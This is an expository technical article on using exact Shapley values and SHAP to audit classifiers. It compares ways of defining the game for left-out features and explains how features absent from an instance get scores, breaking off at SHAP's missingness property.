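# Auditing classifiers with exact Shapley values, including the scores of absent features

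## Shapley values and what they score in a classifier

A Shapley value is one player's share of what a group earns together, under a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Machine learning researchers apply the rule to classifiers, programs that assign labels to inputs. The players are the features of a single input, the earnings are the classifier's output for that input, and each feature's share can be positive, negative or zero.

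One use for such numbers is auditing what a classifier relies on. Two classifiers can be right equally often on the same test data even if one uses the features an expert would look at and the other uses an accident of how the data were collected. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, treat it as normal in practical prediction for many models to reach near-identical performance with different features, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect in 2001. They conclude that accuracy alone cannot justify a choice among such models. In chemistry, for example, Siemers and Bajorath (2023), in *Differences in learning characteristics between support vector machine and random forest models*, trained two kinds of classifier to separate compounds that act on different proteins. The two kinds made nearly indistinguishable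 predictions, which left open whether they relied on the same features.

### Binary features, and two kinds of classifier

A binary feature takes the value 1 or 0. A list of binary features can represent a text, with one position for each word in a fixed vocabulary, set to 1 if the word occurs in the text and 0 if it does not. A molecular fingerprint represents a compound in much the same way, with each position showing whether the compound has a particular substructure. Siemers and Bajorath used a common fingerprint called ECFP4, whose substructures are atoms and their surroundings out to a small number of bonds. Their software folded these into 2,048 positions, so different substructures can share one. A typical drug-like compound has a 1 in only a small fraction of the positions.

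The instance is the single input whose prediction an auditor wants to explain. A feature is present in the instance if its value is 1 and absent if its value is 0.

In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) define a classifier as a function that gives every possible label a number between 0 and 1. An explanation accounts for the number given to one chosen label, normally the predicted one. In their opening example, a simple probabilistic model predicts a 67% chance of survival for a passenger on the Titanic, compared with 32% for passengers in general. The explanation is a list of signed contributions. Being female counts strongly for survival, travelling third class counts against it, and being an adult counts slightly against it.

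The chemical comparison uses two kinds of classifier, decision trees and random forests. A decision tree puts an instance through a series of tests on single features to reach a prediction. A random forest combines many such trees, which differ because each usually learns from a random resample of the training data and each test is chosen from a random subset of the features. The forest averages over its trees to output a probability.

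A support vector machine places a flat boundary, or hyperplane, between two classes that leaves the widest possible gap on either side. If no flat boundary separates the classes, a kernel function, which measures how similar two instances are, in effect moves the data into a space with more dimensions, where one may exist. The output is an instance's distance from the boundary, with a sign that shows which side it is on.

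Shapley's rule can divide either a probability or a distance, since it needs only a real number. But the two outputs have different units, which is why Siemers and Bajorath obtained values of different magnitude for their forests and their support vector machines. A share of 0.2 in probability therefore cannot be compared with a share of 0.2 in distance.

### Why withholding one feature at a time fails

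Scoring each feature by withholding it alone and recording the change in output can miss the influence of redundant features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate this with a classifier that computes x₁ OR x₂, and an instance in which both features are 1. Withholding either feature leaves the output at 1, because the other feature guarantees it. Both features therefore score zero, and the scores do not account for the output.

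Replacing OR with AND reverses the error. If withholding a feature means setting it to 0, withholding either one lowers the output from 1 to 0. Each feature therefore gets a credit of 1, and the credits add up to 2 for an output of 1. *The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes the same problem for groups of any size. If the full group produces 1 and every smaller group produces 0, removing any member lowers the output by 1, but the total is too small to give every member a credit of 1.

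Both errors come from measuring a feature's effect only in combination with all the other features. The remedy is to measure its effect in combination with every subset of the other features.

### The game and the formula

A cooperative game consists of a set of players N = {1, …, n} and a function v that assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of the players. Each subset is called a coalition, and v(S) is its worth. The empty coalition is worth 0. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. The marginal contribution of employee i to a group S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the amount by which the profit rises when i joins the group.

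The Shapley value of player i is a weighted average of these marginal contributions over all coalitions that do not contain i:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The weights look arbitrary until one writes the same quantity in another way. Let the players arrive one after another, in an order O, and let Pᵢ(O) be the set of players who arrive before i. Then

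$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{O}\bigl[v(P_i(O)\cup\{i\})-v(P_i(O))\bigr]$$

where the sum runs over all n! orders. Exactly |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! of those orders put the members of S, and nobody else, ahead of i, which is where the weight in the coalition formula comes from. It follows that each coalition size carries the same total weight, 1/n. With three players, a player's contribution to the empty coalition has weight 1/3, the contributions to the two one-player coalitions have 1/6 each, and the contribution to the pair has 1/3. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, preferred the version with orders when he explained the idea to economists: the value is what a player can expect to add to a coalition that forms at random.

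Now the AND classifier again, f = x₁ AND x₂, at the instance (1, 1). The players are the two features. Let the worth of a coalition be the classifier's output when the features in the coalition keep their values and the left-out features, those outside it, are set to 0. The four worths are:

$$v(\varnothing)=0,\quad v(\{1\})=0,\quad v(\{2\})=0,\quad v(\{1,2\})=1$$

The coalition formula gives feature 1 a share of ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.5, and feature 2 gets the same. Whichever feature arrives last completes the condition and is credited with the full 1, and each feature arrives last in one of the two orders. The shares now add up to the output.

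A slightly larger game from Shapley's 1967 paper shows how the rule treats substitutes. One trader holds a left glove, two others hold a right glove each, and a left-right pair sells for a dollar. The owner of the left glove gets 2/3 of the dollar and the other two get 1/6 each. A classifier that computes x₃ AND (x₁ OR x₂) produces the same game at the instance (1, 1, 1), again with left-out features set to 0. Feature 1 changes the output in only one of the six orders, when it arrives after feature 3 and before feature 2. Its share is therefore 1/6, even though withholding it alone from the complete instance would not change the output.

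### Four axioms and a uniqueness theorem

There are endless ways to divide a total. The case for Shapley's rests on four conditions, or axioms, that one might want any rule of division to meet:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N), the worth of the full coalition.
- Symmetry: if two players add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, they get equal shares.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets 0. (Štrumbelj and Kononenko call this the dummy axiom.)
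- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each player's share in it is the sum of that player's shares in the two.

The list of axioms varies a little between texts. The entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics has only three, because its efficiency axiom also covers players who contribute nothing. If the worth of every coalition depends only on its members from some set T, the members of T must divide v(T) among themselves, so players outside T receive nothing.

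For a classifier, efficiency means that the shares add up to the difference between the output for the instance and the output with every feature left out. Subtracting the latter from every worth makes the empty coalition worth 0. Symmetry gives equal shares to features that contribute equally, and the null player axiom gives a share of 0 to features that contribute nothing. Additivity is useful for forests because a forest's output is an average over trees. Its Shapley values are therefore the averages of the values for the single trees, provided that the same rule for left-out features applies throughout.

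Shapley's 1953 uniqueness theorem states that the formula above is the only rule that divides the worth of every game and satisfies all four axioms. A small example shows how the axioms rule out other divisions. Suppose a classifier has the score x₁ + 2x₁x₂, and take the instance (1, 1) with left-out features set to 0. Feature 1 alone is worth 1, feature 2 alone is worth 0, and together they are worth 3. The two features are not interchangeable and neither is a null player, so the first three axioms require only that the shares sum to 3. Additivity then determines the shares, because the game is the sum of one in which feature 1 contributes 1 by itself and one in which the pair contributes 2 jointly. In the first game, feature 2 is a null player, so the shares are 1 and 0. In the second, the features are interchangeable, so the shares are 1 and 1. Adding the two games gives feature 1 a share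 of 2 and feature 2 a share of 1.

The same argument works for every game, since any game breaks down into pieces of this kind, one for each non-empty coalition T, with an amount I(T) that appears only when all members of T are in. Štrumbelj and Kononenko call these amounts interactions and build their method on them, giving each feature an equal part of every interaction in which it takes part:

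$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{I(T)}{|T|}$$

One argument for splitting an interaction equally among the features involved is that it would not exist without each of them. This is a sensible convention, and calling the split "fair" mostly means accepting it. Nothing in the mathematics rules out the view that one half of a conjunction deserves more credit than the other.

The theorem characterises a rule that covers many games at once, and additivity does not constrain a single game in isolation. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that a smaller family of games is enough. To determine the value of one given game, the axioms need to hold only on the games that can be built by adding and subtracting its subgames, which are versions of the game in which only some of the players count. An auditor who cares about one classifier and one instance still has to accept the axioms for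 that family of related games.

A larger gap lies in the choice of v. Chen and colleagues point out that a machine learning model is not itself a cooperative game and has to be turned into one. A trained classifier expects a value for every feature, but v(S) requires an output when only the features in S are known. The axioms don't determine what should replace the rest. For the OR classifier, Štrumbelj and Kononenko average the output over all possible values of the left-out features. The average is 3/4 when nothing is known, and the output is certain to be 1 once either feature is known to be 1. The features therefore split the remaining 1/4, and each gets 1/8. If left-out features are set to 0 instead, each gets 1/2. Both answers are exact Shapley values for the same classifier and instance, computed without sampling or local approximation, but each is exact only for the game defined by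 its choice of v.

Shapley values also depend on the scale of the output. The score x₁ + 2x₁x₂ is never negative, so squaring it leaves the ranking of instances unchanged, and any cut-off that separated two instances before has an equivalent on the new scale. But squaring raises the total to be divided from 3 to 9 and changes the shares of features 1 and 2 from 2 and 1 to 5 and 4. Feature 1 had twice the credit of feature 2 and now has only a quarter more. The same problem arises, with less tidy numbers, when an auditor compares shares of a probability with shares of a distance from a boundary.

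### From game theory to SHAP

For half a century, the Shapley value was used mainly in economics and game theory. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, a textbook chapter, credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 paper with the idea of using it to explain single predictions. In 2009 they and their colleagues had already scored features by their effect across all subsets, but they retrained the classifier on each subset to get its output. The 2010 method keeps the original trained classifier and averages its output over the values of the left-out features. Because the number of terms in the full sum grows exponentially with the number of features, the method estimates the sum from a sample of feature orderings. Štrumbelj and Kononenko argued that a method that works on any classifier would help people compare how different models predict the same instance.

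In another paper, published in 2014, the two took the replacement values from training data, an approach later called Shapley sampling values. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee described their early work, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), as an extension of this line. Their 2017 paper, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made the approach popular. In it, Lundberg and Lee observed that six existing explanation methods all produce a constant plus one number per feature, which add up, at least approximately, to the model's output. They proved that Shapley's is the only method of this form with three properties, and named its scores SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. The properties are local accuracy, which corresponds to efficiency; missingness, which gives a score of zero to inputs that count as missing; and consistency, which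 means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition, the feature's score must not fall.

Lundberg and Lee drew openly on older results, including the economist H. Peyton Young's 1985 proof that a condition much like consistency can replace additivity in the uniqueness theorem. Their theorem also has the old limitation that it holds only for a given way of mapping coalitions to model inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, notes that this leaves the choice of value function open.

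The term "SHAP" is now used inconsistently. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values as the Shapley values of one particular game and proposed several ways to approximate them, including KernelSHAP, which samples coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. Siemers and Bajorath use "SHAP" for the approximation and contrast it with exact Shapley values. Readers therefore have to check which game a paper's "SHAP values" belong to and whether they are exact or estimated.

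### Left out or absent

The literature uses the word "absent" for two different things. Chen and colleagues call a feature absent when it is outside the coalition under consideration, whatever its value in the instance. Siemers and Bajorath call a feature absent when the compound does not have the substructure, that is, when its value in the instance is 0. It is safer to say "left out" for the former and to keep "absent" for the latter, because the two distinctions cut across each other:

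| | In the coalition | Left out of the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Present in the instance (value 1) | The classifier receives 1 | A stand-in replaces the 1 |
| Absent from the instance (value 0) | The classifier receives 0 | A stand-in replaces the 0 |

For example, a mail filter might have two features, the words "invoice" and "meeting", and receive a message that contains "invoice" but not "meeting". In the coalition that consists of "meeting" alone, the filter is given the information that "meeting" does not occur, but not whether "invoice" does. Each word is in half of the coalitions, and the same holds for every feature in a vector of any length.

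It is easy to confuse leaving a word out with the word being absent from the message, because one common way to leave a word out is to delete it. Lundberg and Lee describe this practice for LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it. For texts, LIME leaves a word out by setting its count to zero, which produces the same input as a message that never had the word. If the message already lacks the word, deletion changes nothing. With a different replacement value, such as the word's value in another message, leaving out an absent word can change its value from 0 to 1, and the output can change too.

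## What the classifier is taken to output when features are left out

The worth of a coalition S depends on the rule that supplies values for the left-out features. If x is the instance and S̄ is the set of left-out features, then f(x_S, r_S̄) is the output when the features in S keep their values from x and those in S̄ take theirs from another input r. The common rules differ mainly in where r comes from.

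### The rules and what they require

The baseline game takes every replacement value from one fixed reference input x′:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})$$

Replacing absent features with their values in a baseline input x′ requires no data, only a model that can be run on any input. The scores then depend on the choice of x′, and the meaning of the popular all-zero baseline depends on how the features are coded. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model whose features include height, weight and gender. If male is coded as 0, being male gets a score of 0. If male is coded as 1, the same man gets a score of −10 for being male from an equivalent model, because the zeros now describe a different person. Using the average of each feature as the baseline removes the discrepancy, but nobody in the data has the average gender value.

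The uniform game averages over every combination of values that the left-out features could take, with equal weight for each. If R is the set of those combinations,

$$v(S)=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R} f(x_S,\,r)$$

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's treatment of the OR classifier averages the output over all combinations of possible values for the left-out features, weighting each combination equally. This rule requires only a list of each feature's possible values, so the inputs it averages over can be far from realistic. In a molecular fingerprint, it sets half of the left-out positions to 1 on average, far more than in a typical compound.

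In the marginal game the replacement values come from background data, a sample of m real inputs r⁽¹⁾, …, r⁽ᵐ⁾:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f\bigl(x_S,\,r^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

The second equality is exact if the auditor treats the sample as the distribution. All left-out features in one evaluation come from the same row, which preserves the dependence among them and removes only their dependence on the features in S. The marginal game is thus an average of baseline games, one for each row, and by additivity each feature's Shapley value is the average of its Shapley values in those games.

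A variant draws each left-out feature from a different row, which also breaks the relations among the left-out features and can change the results a lot. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gives the example of the function x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are binary, always equal, and 1 half the time. The average output is 0.5 if the rows stay intact and 0.25 if the features come from separate rows, so the total to be divided among the features also changes.

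The conditional game uses what the known features reveal about the others:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Conditioning on the known features gives the model only realistic inputs, but the auditor needs a separate conditional distribution for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions. The simplest estimate for a coalition S is the average output over the data rows that match the instance on the features in S. If there are many features, or some are continuous, there may be few or no such rows besides the instance itself. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the extreme case, in which each of the instance's values occurs nowhere else in the data. Any one feature then identifies the instance, so the first feature in each order gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same score. They showed that this can happen in practice with a linear model of diabetes progression,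 fitted to 442 patients and ten features. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical scores. The auditor can also include rows that nearly match the instance, or fit a statistical model of how the features depend on one another, but the scores then depend on the smoothing or the second model as well as on the classifier.

Retraining avoids replacement values altogether. For each coalition one trains a new classifier f_S that has only the features in S as inputs:

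$$v(S)=f_S(x_S)$$

Retraining on every subset of the n features takes 2ⁿ rounds of training, and the classifier under audit supplies only the worth of the full set. The Shapley values therefore describe a training procedure and a dataset more than one trained model. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) traces a related practice in statistics back to 1987. Statisticians divide R², the proportion of variance that a linear regression explains, among the predictors by refitting the regression on subsets of them.

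Retraining and the conditional game would give the same worths if training always found the true probability of the label given the known features. This is because averaging the full model's probabilities over the left-out features, given the known ones, yields the probability given the known ones alone. Real training doesn't fully reach the true probability, and the size of the error varies from coalition to coalition.

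Other rules apply to particular kinds of model. Exact methods for support vector machines, for instance, compute the kernel from the coalition's features only. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude from this variety that the uniqueness theorem cannot justify any one set of scores, and they propose stating the axioms as conditions on the model itself. The null player axiom, for example, then requires a score of 0 for any feature that never affects the model's output. They also add two conditions. Changing a feature's units or zero point must not affect its score, provided that the baseline changes with it. And if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature's value must not lower its score. Only the Shapley values of the baseline game satisfy these requirements together with symmetry, a slightly stronger form of additivity and some technical conditions. This result closes part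 of the gap left by the original theorem, but an auditor still has to choose the baseline.

### One copied feature, three answers

Suppose a classifier computes f = x₁. A second feature x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, each is 1 half the time, and the instance is (1, 1). Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this case to compare the marginal and conditional games. With the zero baseline added, the worths and the resulting shares are:

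| | Zero baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(∅) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v({1}) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v({2}) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| v({1, 2}) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of x₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Share of x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The copy gets a Shapley value of 0 under both the zero baseline and the marginal game. The values sum to 1 under the zero baseline, which compares the output of 1 with an output of 0, and to 0.5 under the marginal game, which compares it with the average output of 0.5.

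The marginal and conditional games have the same total and differ only in the worth of {2}. In the marginal game, knowing that x₂ = 1 does not affect the values drawn for x₁, which is still 1 in half of the draws. In the conditional game, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1. Whichever feature arrives first therefore gets credit for the whole rise of 0.5, and the other adds nothing. Each feature arrives first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.25.

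This does not breach the null player axiom, even though the classifier does not use x₂. Janzing and colleagues explain that the axiom concerns players in the game, and in the conditional game x₂ does change the worth of a coalition. Retraining would give the same shares as the conditional game if the label were x₁ itself, because a classifier trained only on the copy would predict the label perfectly.

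### True to the model or true to the data

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of game as a tension between being "true to the model" (the marginal game) and being "true to the data" (the conditional game). The labels come from the title of a 2020 paper by Hugh Chen and others.

The argument for the marginal game that Janzing and colleagues offer is causal. They distinguish the true features of an object from the numbers that somebody feeds into a program. Out in the world, features influence one another or share common causes, so that observing one is evidence about the rest. The program's output, however, depends on its inputs and on nothing else, and one can change one input while leaving the others alone. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(X_S = x_S) stands for setting the features in S to given values,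 as opposed to observing them there. If Y is the program's output, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the worth of S in the marginal game. The derivation requires no knowledge of how the features affect one another in the world. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional game and used the marginal average as an approximation that is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues instead consider the marginal average the right quantity, and they warn against attempts to "improve" the software by estimating the conditional average more accurately.

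Their experiments support marginal scores less strongly than their causal argument does. They used linear models, took αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]) as the true contribution of a feature with coefficient αⱼ, and measured how much each kind of score differed from it. They ran the comparison on simulated data with three and with ten features, and on smartphone recordings of human activity, and the marginal scores came closer. But for a linear model, that formula is exactly the Shapley value of the marginal game, even when the features are dependent, so using it as the benchmark assumes that the marginal scores are correct.

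The practical objection to the conditional game in an audit is that it can give a large score to a feature the model does not use. Sundararajan and Najmi imagine a fairness reviewer who sees such a score for a prohibited feature and might wrongly conclude that the model depends on it. In their diabetes model, seven of the ten features played no part in the prediction, yet all seven received nonzero conditional scores.

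Defenders of the conditional game can use the same example to support it. A lender may leave a protected characteristic out of its model but include the applicant's neighbourhood, which stands in for it. Kumar and colleagues relate the conditional game to the view that a feature's influence includes whatever other features reveal about it. On that view, a non-zero score for the unused characteristic is a useful warning that the model may be using a proxy.

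The most serious objection to the marginal game is that it can run the model on unrealistic inputs. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with three features, where the third is the product of the other two. If an auditor fixes the first two and draws the third from the background data, almost every resulting input violates the product rule. The training data contained no such inputs, so the model's outputs on them may be arbitrary, but the scores still average over them. Kumar and colleagues also cite Slack and others (2020), who exploited this weakness. They built classifiers that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates, so that the scores make the classifiers look fair.

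The copied feature shows how much can depend on impossible inputs. Take any classifier g that outputs 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for (0, 0), and let a = g(1, 0) and b = g(0, 1) be its outputs for the two combinations that never occur. The marginal shares at (1, 1) work out as

$$\phi_1=\frac{1+a-b}{4},\qquad \phi_2=\frac{1-a+b}{4}$$

The classifier f = x₁ has a = 1 and b = 0, which gives (0.5, 0). A classifier that uses only the copy has a = 0 and b = 1, which gives (0, 0.5). These two classifiers make the same prediction for every input in the data, and the marginal game gives them different values only because their predictions would differ on inputs that the data rule out. In the conditional game both get (0.25, 0.25), as does every other choice of a and b.

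An auditor therefore cannot use the conditional game to learn which of two interchangeable features a classifier uses. Whether the marginal answer is useful depends on why the two features agree. If one is a copy of the other by definition, a and b are of little interest, and for a flexible model they may be arbitrary results of training. If the features only happened to agree in the data collected so far, an input like (1, 0) may turn up later, and the auditor needs to know the classifier's output for it.

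Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22 and add another difficulty with the conditional game, that someone has to decide which features count as players. For example, suppose a classifier computes x_A AND x_B, where the two features are independent and each is 1 half the time. For the instance (1, 1), the conditional game gives each feature 0.375. If we add a feature C that always equals B and that the classifier doesn't use, the formulas Kumar and colleagues derive for this situation give A about 0.417 and B and C about 0.167 each. A's score rises although neither A nor the classifier has changed. Two auditors who disagree only about whether to list C would therefore report different scores, and C might be a protected characteristic. In the marginal game, A and B still get 0.375 each and C gets 0.

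The list of players also explains an apparent failure of additivity. Sundararajan and Najmi report that the conditional scores of a sum of two functions can differ from the sum of the functions' scores, which would be a problem for forests. In their example, a feature gets 22.5 for one function, 0 for the other and 13.25 for the sum. This happens because they score each function using only the features that occur in it. If both features are players for every function, the feature gets 11.25 for the first function and 2 for the second, which add up to 13.25.

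Frye and colleagues propose settling some of these cases with causal knowledge. If B is known to cause C, their method counts only the orders in which B is added before C, so a redundant C gets a score of zero and the other scores stay as they were. This gives up the symmetry axiom, and Kumar and colleagues object that the scores then depend on how much the auditor knows about causes.

Others build the causal relations into the game itself. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a salary that depends on age, education and seniority. To compute the worth of education alone, the marginal game draws age and seniority independently of education, so it misses education's effect on seniority. The conditional game captures that effect but also treats education as evidence about age, which education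 does not affect. The paper instead sets v(S) to the expected salary after an intervention in the world that gives the features in S their values. This requires a known causal graph and enough data to identify the effect for every coalition. The resulting scores also describe what affects salaries, whereas an auditor usually wants to know what affects the program's predictions.

The word "interventional" has become ambiguous as a result. In much of the literature it means the marginal game, where the intervention is on a program's inputs. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps the word for that meaning and reserves "causal" for methods that model real-world relations among the features.

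Two objections by Kumar and colleagues apply whichever game is used, even if all features are independent. First, if a model multiplies its features together and each feature averages 0, every coalition short of the full one is worth 0. The Shapley values again divide the interaction equally among the features, even if one feature is far larger than the rest. Second, a score can mislead people who use it as advice. Suppose a model computes 2 − (x − 1)², with x normally distributed around 0 with a variance of 1. The average output is 0, so a person with x = 1 gets an output of 2 and a Shapley value of 2. This output is the maximum, so any change in x lowers it, although the positive score may suggest that a higher x would help. The score compares the person with an average and contains no information about the effect of a small change.

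In practice, the choice of game changes the ranking of features. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight variants on five datasets about risks such as credit default and fraud. The marginal game and its variant with separately drawn features largely agreed with each other. The conditional game differed from both and spread credit over more features. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues attribute the difference to the definitions, but some of it could be estimation error, because they computed the scores with a trained approximation. Its top feature matched that of a more careful estimate about 80% of the time for the marginal game and only 63% for the conditional one.

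### The background data and the question

An auditor who uses the marginal game still has to choose the background data. For the classifier f = x₁ and an instance with x₁ = 1, the marginal score of x₁ is 1 − q, where q is the proportion of background rows in which x₁ is 1. The score is 0.5 if the background is the whole dataset and 1 if it is only the rows that the classifier labels 0. If the background is only the rows labeled 1, the score is 0, even though x₁ alone determines the output. More generally, a feature that has the same value in every background row as in the instance gets a marginal score of 0, however the classifier uses it.

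A feature whose value matches the baseline gets no credit, which can be misleading but can also be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using this property to explain a refused loan. If the baseline matches the applicant in everything the applicant cannot change, such as age, all the credit goes to features the applicant can change.

Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, argues that the question should determine the background, where common practice takes the full training set or a random subset for convenience. The argument starts from efficiency. For a background distribution Q,

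$$\sum_i\phi_i=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_Q[f]$$

so the scores always explain why the output is f(x) and not the average output over Q. If the question is why a classifier labelled an instance positive and not negative, the natural reference is the decision boundary, where a classifier's score is 0. Hentschel would fill the background with observed instances whose scores are close to 0. With more than two classes there is a boundary for each pair of classes, and asking why an image of a digit came out as a 5 and not a 9 requires a different background from asking why it did not come out as a 4.

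For the more general question of why an output differs from the model's average, Hentschel proposes a background of real instances whose individual outputs are all close to that average. The full dataset has the same average output but includes very high and very low outputs, and using it as the background gives different scores. One example is the regression model (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, which has two independent features that average 0 and an average output of 2. Because the model is a sum of separate terms, the score of x₂ is its value minus its average in the background. That average is 0 in the full population. Among instances with an output near 2, it is about 0.56, because an instance with a typical x₁ reaches 2 only if its x₂ is above average. An instance with x₂ = 0 therefore gets a score for x₂ of 0 against the full population and about −0.56 against the instances with outputs near 2.

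Hentschel also compared five backgrounds for a neural network that recognises handwritten digits in 8 by 8 pixel images with a test accuracy of 98%. For each background, Hentschel measured the distance, on a standardised scale, between the network's average output over the background and its average output over the data. The distance was 2.13 for an all-black image, 0.83 for the average image, 0.27 for a random sample of 100 training images, 0.28 for a set of 100 simulated images and 0.16 for the proposed background of 100 real images. The proposed background had an advantage on this test because its selection procedure minimises a distance of this kind, but the figures for the single images show how far a conventional baseline can shift the reference output against which predictions are explained.

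The effect of choosing a background at random may matter more to an auditor. Hentschel drew 1,000 random samples of 100 images to use as backgrounds, keeping the network and the explained images fixed. The scores changed by about 10% of their typical size between samples, and any two samples had on average about 92% of their ten most important pixels in common. Each set of scores can be exact for its own background and still differ from the next. If two classifiers are scored with different backgrounds, some of the difference between their scores can therefore come from the backgrounds.

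Hentschel's construction removes the random variation but makes that comparison harder in another way. It uses a fitted model's outputs to select the background, so two classifiers trained on the same data will generally have different backgrounds. An auditor comparing them must either accept two reference populations or use a common one that may not be neutral for both. The construction also does not make the inputs in the marginal game more realistic, because the game still combines some features of the instance with others from a background row. Hentschel treats the choice between the marginal and conditional games as a separate issue and leaves it open.

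## How a feature that the instance lacks gets a score

A word that is missing from a message can affect a mail filter's prediction as much as a word that is present. Suppose a filter flags a message if it contains "invoice" but not "meeting", so that f = x₁(1 − x₂), with x₁ for "invoice" and x₂ for "meeting". For a message that contains only "invoice", x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and changing either value would change the output from 1 to 0.

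The marginal game credits both values. If "invoice" occurs in half of the background messages and "meeting" in 40% of them, independently of each other, the worths are:

$$v(\varnothing)=0.3,\quad v(\{1\})=0.6,\quad v(\{2\})=0.5,\quad v(\{1,2\})=1$$

Knowing that "meeting" is absent raises the expected output by 0.2 if nothing else is known, and by 0.4 if "invoice" is known to be present. The absence of "meeting" therefore gets a score of 0.3, the average of the two, and the presence of "invoice" gets 0.4. In a message that lacks both words, the absence of "meeting" gets only 0.1, because it doesn't change the expected output once "invoice" is known to be absent.

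### The linear case

For a linear score f(x) = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ, the marginal game has a simple solution. Averaging a linear score over the background values of the left-out features is the same as inserting their means x̄ⱼ:

$$v(S)=b+\sum_{j\in S}w_jx_j+\sum_{j\notin S}w_j\bar x_j$$

When feature i joins a coalition, wᵢxᵢ replaces wᵢx̄ᵢ and nothing else changes. The marginal contribution is therefore the same for every coalition, and so is any weighted average of it:

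$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\bar x_i)$$

Lundberg and Lee give this formula, which they credit to Štrumbelj and Kononenko. They assume independent features, but the derivation for the marginal game does not need that assumption. They also give b as the constant to which the scores are added, but the total equals the output only if the constant is the average output, b + Σ wⱼx̄ⱼ.

The mean of a binary feature is the proportion pᵢ of background inputs that have it, so a present feature gets wᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and an absent one gets −wᵢpᵢ. An absent feature's score has the opposite sign to its weight and is larger in size the more common the feature is. Lacking a feature that most inputs have can therefore move the classifier's score far from its average.

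Consider a classifier that outputs 2x₁ − 3x₂, with feature frequencies of 0.5 and 0.4. The instance (1, 0) has the first feature and lacks the second. The present feature gets a score of 2(1 − 0.5) = 1.0, and the absent feature gets a larger score of −3(0 − 0.4) = 1.2. The two scores add up to 2.2, the difference between the output for the instance, 2, and the average output, −0.2.

### Which value counts as absence

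With an all-zero baseline, the absent feature in this example gets a score of 0. So does every absent feature in any classifier, linear or not, because leaving the feature out replaces a 0 with a 0.

Now suppose that somebody recodes the second feature as its negation, x₂′ = 1 − x₂, so that the column records "does not contain" where it used to record "contains". The same classifier is then 2x₁ + 3x₂′ − 3, and the same instance is (1, 1). The scores under the two codings are:

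| | Zero baseline, original coding | Zero baseline, recoded | Marginal, either coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for the instance | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Output with every feature left out | 0 | −3 | −0.2 |
| Score of feature 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Score of feature 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.2 |

Recoding raises the zero-baseline score of feature 2 from 0 to 3, although neither the classifier nor the instance has changed. In the marginal game, the background data are recoded along with the instance, so the weight and the difference from the mean both change sign and their product stays at 1.2.

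A score of 0 for an absent feature under a zero baseline therefore does not show that the classifier ignores the absence. The score is 0 because the absence is coded as 0. An auditor can avoid the jump by recoding the baseline as well, so that it has x₂′ = 1, but then has to decide which state of the feature is neutral. For words, absence is a reasonable choice, because an empty message has a 0 in every position and an auditor may well want to know why a message scores higher than an empty one. A feature such as gender, which Chen and colleagues used to illustrate the same problem, has no neutral state.

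The marginal score does not depend on the coding, but it does depend on the background data. If 80% of the background inputs had feature 2, the score for its absence would be 2.4 instead of 1.2.

### What SHAP's missingness property requires

Missingness, one of the three properties in Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem, can seem to forbid scores for absent features. As Lundberg and Lee put it, features missing in the original input must have no impact. In symbols:

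$$x'_i=0\;\Rightarrow\;\phi_i=0$$

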